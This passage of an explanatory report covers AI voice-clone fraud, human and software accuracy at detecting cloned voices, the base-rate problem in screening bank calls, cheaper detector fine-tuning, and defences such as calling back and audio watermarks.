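Criminals also imitate officials. In October 2026, police said that scammers had used AI to clone a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026). A 2025 FBI alert was about a messaging campaign that impersonated senior US officials.

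In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that the man who made the audio received $150 and used a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls was later fined $6 million.

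Family-emergency calls are harder to document because few people record them. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) describes a mother who heard what sounded like her terrified daughter and spent five hours caught up in a fake kidnapping. In cases like this, the victim's own judgement is often the only evidence that software produced the voice.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

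Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service, using two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered yes about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two different people who sounded alike.

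Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier.

Accuracy was lower still in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), in which 172 people aged 18 to 30 classified 53.95% of voices correctly. They judged 49% of the clones to be real and 44% of the real voices to be clones. Their confidence barely indicated whether they were right. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.83 for correct answers and 3.74 for wrong ones, and a second measure suggested that it was slightly misleading. These listeners also knew that some of the voices were fake, unlike someone who answers an unexpected call.

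Studies vary widely in how accurately people detect fake speech. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 experiments, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. Several used fakes from the ASVspoof datasets of 2021 or earlier, so the higher figures may overstate how well people would do against current clones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners did worse than chance on the opening seconds of scam calls. That sample is very small, and the fakes were generic AI voices, not clones of particular people.

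*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, though it tested unfamiliar voices. But in one experiment that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, people recognised a clone only 37% of the time even though it imitated a professor they knew. A parent knows a child's voice far better than a student knows a professor's, so neither source shows how well a parent would recognise a clone of their child, especially in a panic.

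The evidence on training listeners to detect fake speech is mixed. One of the reviewed studies found that training sessions improved detection. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

Software usually does better than this. Detectors trained on similar recordings had error rates of roughly 8% to 21% on the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The comparison is rough because the clips differ. A test set also contains a much larger share of fakes than calls to a bank do.

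### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank screens a million calls, of which 100 use a fake voice. Nobody knows the true number, but fakes are surely a small minority. A detector that misclassifies 8% of fake calls and 8% of real ones would catch 92 of the fakes. It would also flag 79,992 of the 999,900 real calls, so only about one flagged call in 870 would be fake.

An error rate of 8% is close to the best cross-corpus results on In-The-Wild in the main comparisons of adaptation methods. At 0.3%, which good detectors reach on ASVspoof 2019 LA, the same bank would catch almost all the fakes and flag about 3,000 real calls, so about one flagged call in 31 would be fake.

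In general, let π be the share of calls that are fake. As before, $P_{fa}$ is the share of fakes that the detector accepts and $P_{miss}$ the share of real calls that it rejects. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-P_{fa})}{\pi\,(1-P_{fa}) + (1-\pi)\,P_{miss}}.$$

When π is very small, $P_{miss}$ matters most. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector in this example could reject at most about one real call in 10,000.

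The difference between adaptation methods looks small on this scale. In *KanAdapter*, the error on In-The-Wild was 8.34% with full fine-tuning and 10.94% with LoRA. At those rates, one flag in 911 would be right with full fine-tuning and one in 1,229 with LoRA. Neither detector would be usable at the threshold where its two error rates are equal.

A real service would therefore choose a threshold that flags fewer real calls but misses more fakes. The table estimates this trade-off by assuming that the scores of real and fake calls follow bell curves of the same width. An EER of 8% puts the centres of the curves 2.8 standard deviations apart, and an EER of 0.3% puts them 5.5 apart.

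| Detector's EER | Real calls flagged | Fakes caught, out of 100 | Fakes missed | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 79,992 | 92 | 8 | 1 in 870 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 39 | 61 | 1 in 27 |
| 8% | 100 | 18 | 82 | 1 in 6.5 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 1 in 31 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 99 | 1 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.3% | 100 | 96 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

With the weaker detector, reducing the false alarms to 100 means missing 82 of the 100 fakes. The better detector would still catch 96.

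These estimates depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the assumption. A bank would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own calls, which takes a lot of data. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 7,355 real clips in the ASVspoof 2019 LA evaluation set would produce less than one false alarm on average. A threshold chosen on one kind of recording may also work badly on another, as it did for one of Firc and colleagues' simplified detectors.

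The bank can also make a larger share of its flags correct by screening fewer calls. If it checks only callers who want to send a large sum to a new account, perhaps one call in 100 is fake. Even if the detector misclassifies 8% of real calls and 8% of fake ones, about one flag in ten would then be correct. A newsroom that examines suspicious clips sees a much higher share of fakes. If half of its clips are fake, 92% of its flags are correct at the same error rates.

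The response to a flag also matters. Blocking 1,000 genuine customers to stop 39 frauds might be unacceptable, but making about 1,000 extra phone calls to check might be well worth it.

### Who gains from cheaper adaptation

Organisations that have suitable recordings but little hardware gain the most. A bank, for instance, has genuine calls that have passed through its phone system. It could generate fakes, play them through the same system, and tune a detector to that channel on one graphics card, without having to send its customers' voices to an outside company. Matching the training audio to the channel can help a great deal, as Tak and colleagues found with telephone calls, though they used full fine-tuning.

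A newsroom may care more about language, since the open detectors fine-tuned on Deepfake-Eval-2024 were less accurate outside English. With LoRA, a small laboratory could train a version for each language and distribute each as a small file. It could also respond quickly to a new generator by making its own examples of the generator's speech and training overnight, provided it takes steps to keep the detector accurate on older attacks.

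For a detector of the usual size, parameter-efficient adaptation is mostly a convenience, since full fine-tuning is also possible on a consumer graphics card. An organisation that can pay staff to collect and label recordings can probably also pay for a few more hours of computing.

The memory savings matter more for larger models. Full fine-tuning of XLS-R (2B), which has 2.2 billion parameters, needs about 35 GB for weights, gradients and Adam's running averages, plus memory for activations. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 4.4 GB in 16-bit form. A 24 GB graphics card could therefore train the LoRA version with small enough batches, but ordinary full fine-tuning would require moving some of the data off the card. The finished detector would still be about seven times the usual size, so running it on every call would take a lot of computation.

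### What cheaper training leaves unsolved

A laboratory can produce as many training clips as it needs with a generator that it can buy or download. It can't do this for a private tool or one it doesn't know about, and few recordings of actual frauds are available. The methods that train the fewest parameters may also learn too little from a small sample. In Oiso and colleagues' tests on In-The-Wild with 50 clips, full fine-tuning helped far more than prompt tuning, so it might be the better choice for a laboratory with that many examples of a new attack.

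Fake speech is hard to detect in phone calls, even when it comes from a familiar generator. Phone networks compress the sound, and people often speak in short turns, which give a detector little audio to analyze. A service could combine the scores from several turns, but its warning would come later in the call.

Detection during a call is hard for other reasons too. Barrington and colleagues point out that most methods analyse recordings afterwards, and that monitoring every phone line and video call would raise privacy concerns. In a family-emergency scam, no bank or newsroom is part of the call, so the detector would have to run on the victim's phone or in the network. LoRA doesn't help with this, because it reduces only the resources needed for training.

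Some impersonation involves no synthetic speech. Prosecutors in the New York case say that one defendant mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script for the calls. If he spoke in his own voice, even a perfect detector would have classified those calls as bona fide. It could still have detected the CEO's cloned voice earlier in the scheme.

Attackers can also test their fakes against public detectors and use only the ones that pass. An organisation can make this harder by keeping its adapted detector private, but then independent researchers can't look for its weaknesses either. Keeping the adapter private may not offer much protection if the underlying speech model is public, because detectors built on the same model may make similar mistakes. The published comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning don't test which is harder to evade in this way.

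### Calling back, provenance records and watermarks

The simplest safeguard, which requires no analysis of the voice, is for the recipient to hang up and call the person back on a number they already have. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, gives families this advice in *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026). A call-back works equally well whether the voice comes from a new generator or a human mimic, and whether or not the phone line is poor. Families can also agree on a safe word in advance, as a voice expert recommends in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026).

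Call-backs fail if the criminal controls the second contact. In the New York case, the employee also spoke to a lawyer, which may have felt like independent confirmation, but the supposed CEO had chosen the lawyer. A company would need to call a number from its own records. Even that can fail after a SIM swap, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. In a fake kidnapping, the caller may pressure the victim to stay on the line, so a second person may have to make the call-back.

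Another defence is to mark audio when someone creates it, using a provenance record or a watermark. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how people have edited it. This can help a newsroom verify a recording, but an ordinary phone call carries only the sound, so the record is lost. A watermark is a faint signal in the sound itself that matching software can find. It is more likely to survive a call, although compression and noise can damage it.

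Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide or use AI systems have had to label AI-made content that looks authentic under EU law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Further duties took effect on 2 December, including technical marking of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026).

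These rules could help against criminals who use ordinary commercial services, as the maker of the Biden call did. If the service adds a watermark that survives the call, software can look for that known signal instead of the traces of an unfamiliar synthesiser. Genuine speech contains no such signal, so false alarms should be much rarer than with a detector. But a missing watermark doesn't show that a voice is real, because criminals won't label their own fakes and can choose software that adds no watermark.

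Calling back is a cheaper and more reliable way to verify a bank transfer request or a call from a relative than any detector in the published tests. A detector is more useful for an anonymous recording circulating online. A reporter can call the supposed speaker, but a politician who did say something embarrassing has a reason to claim the recording is fake.
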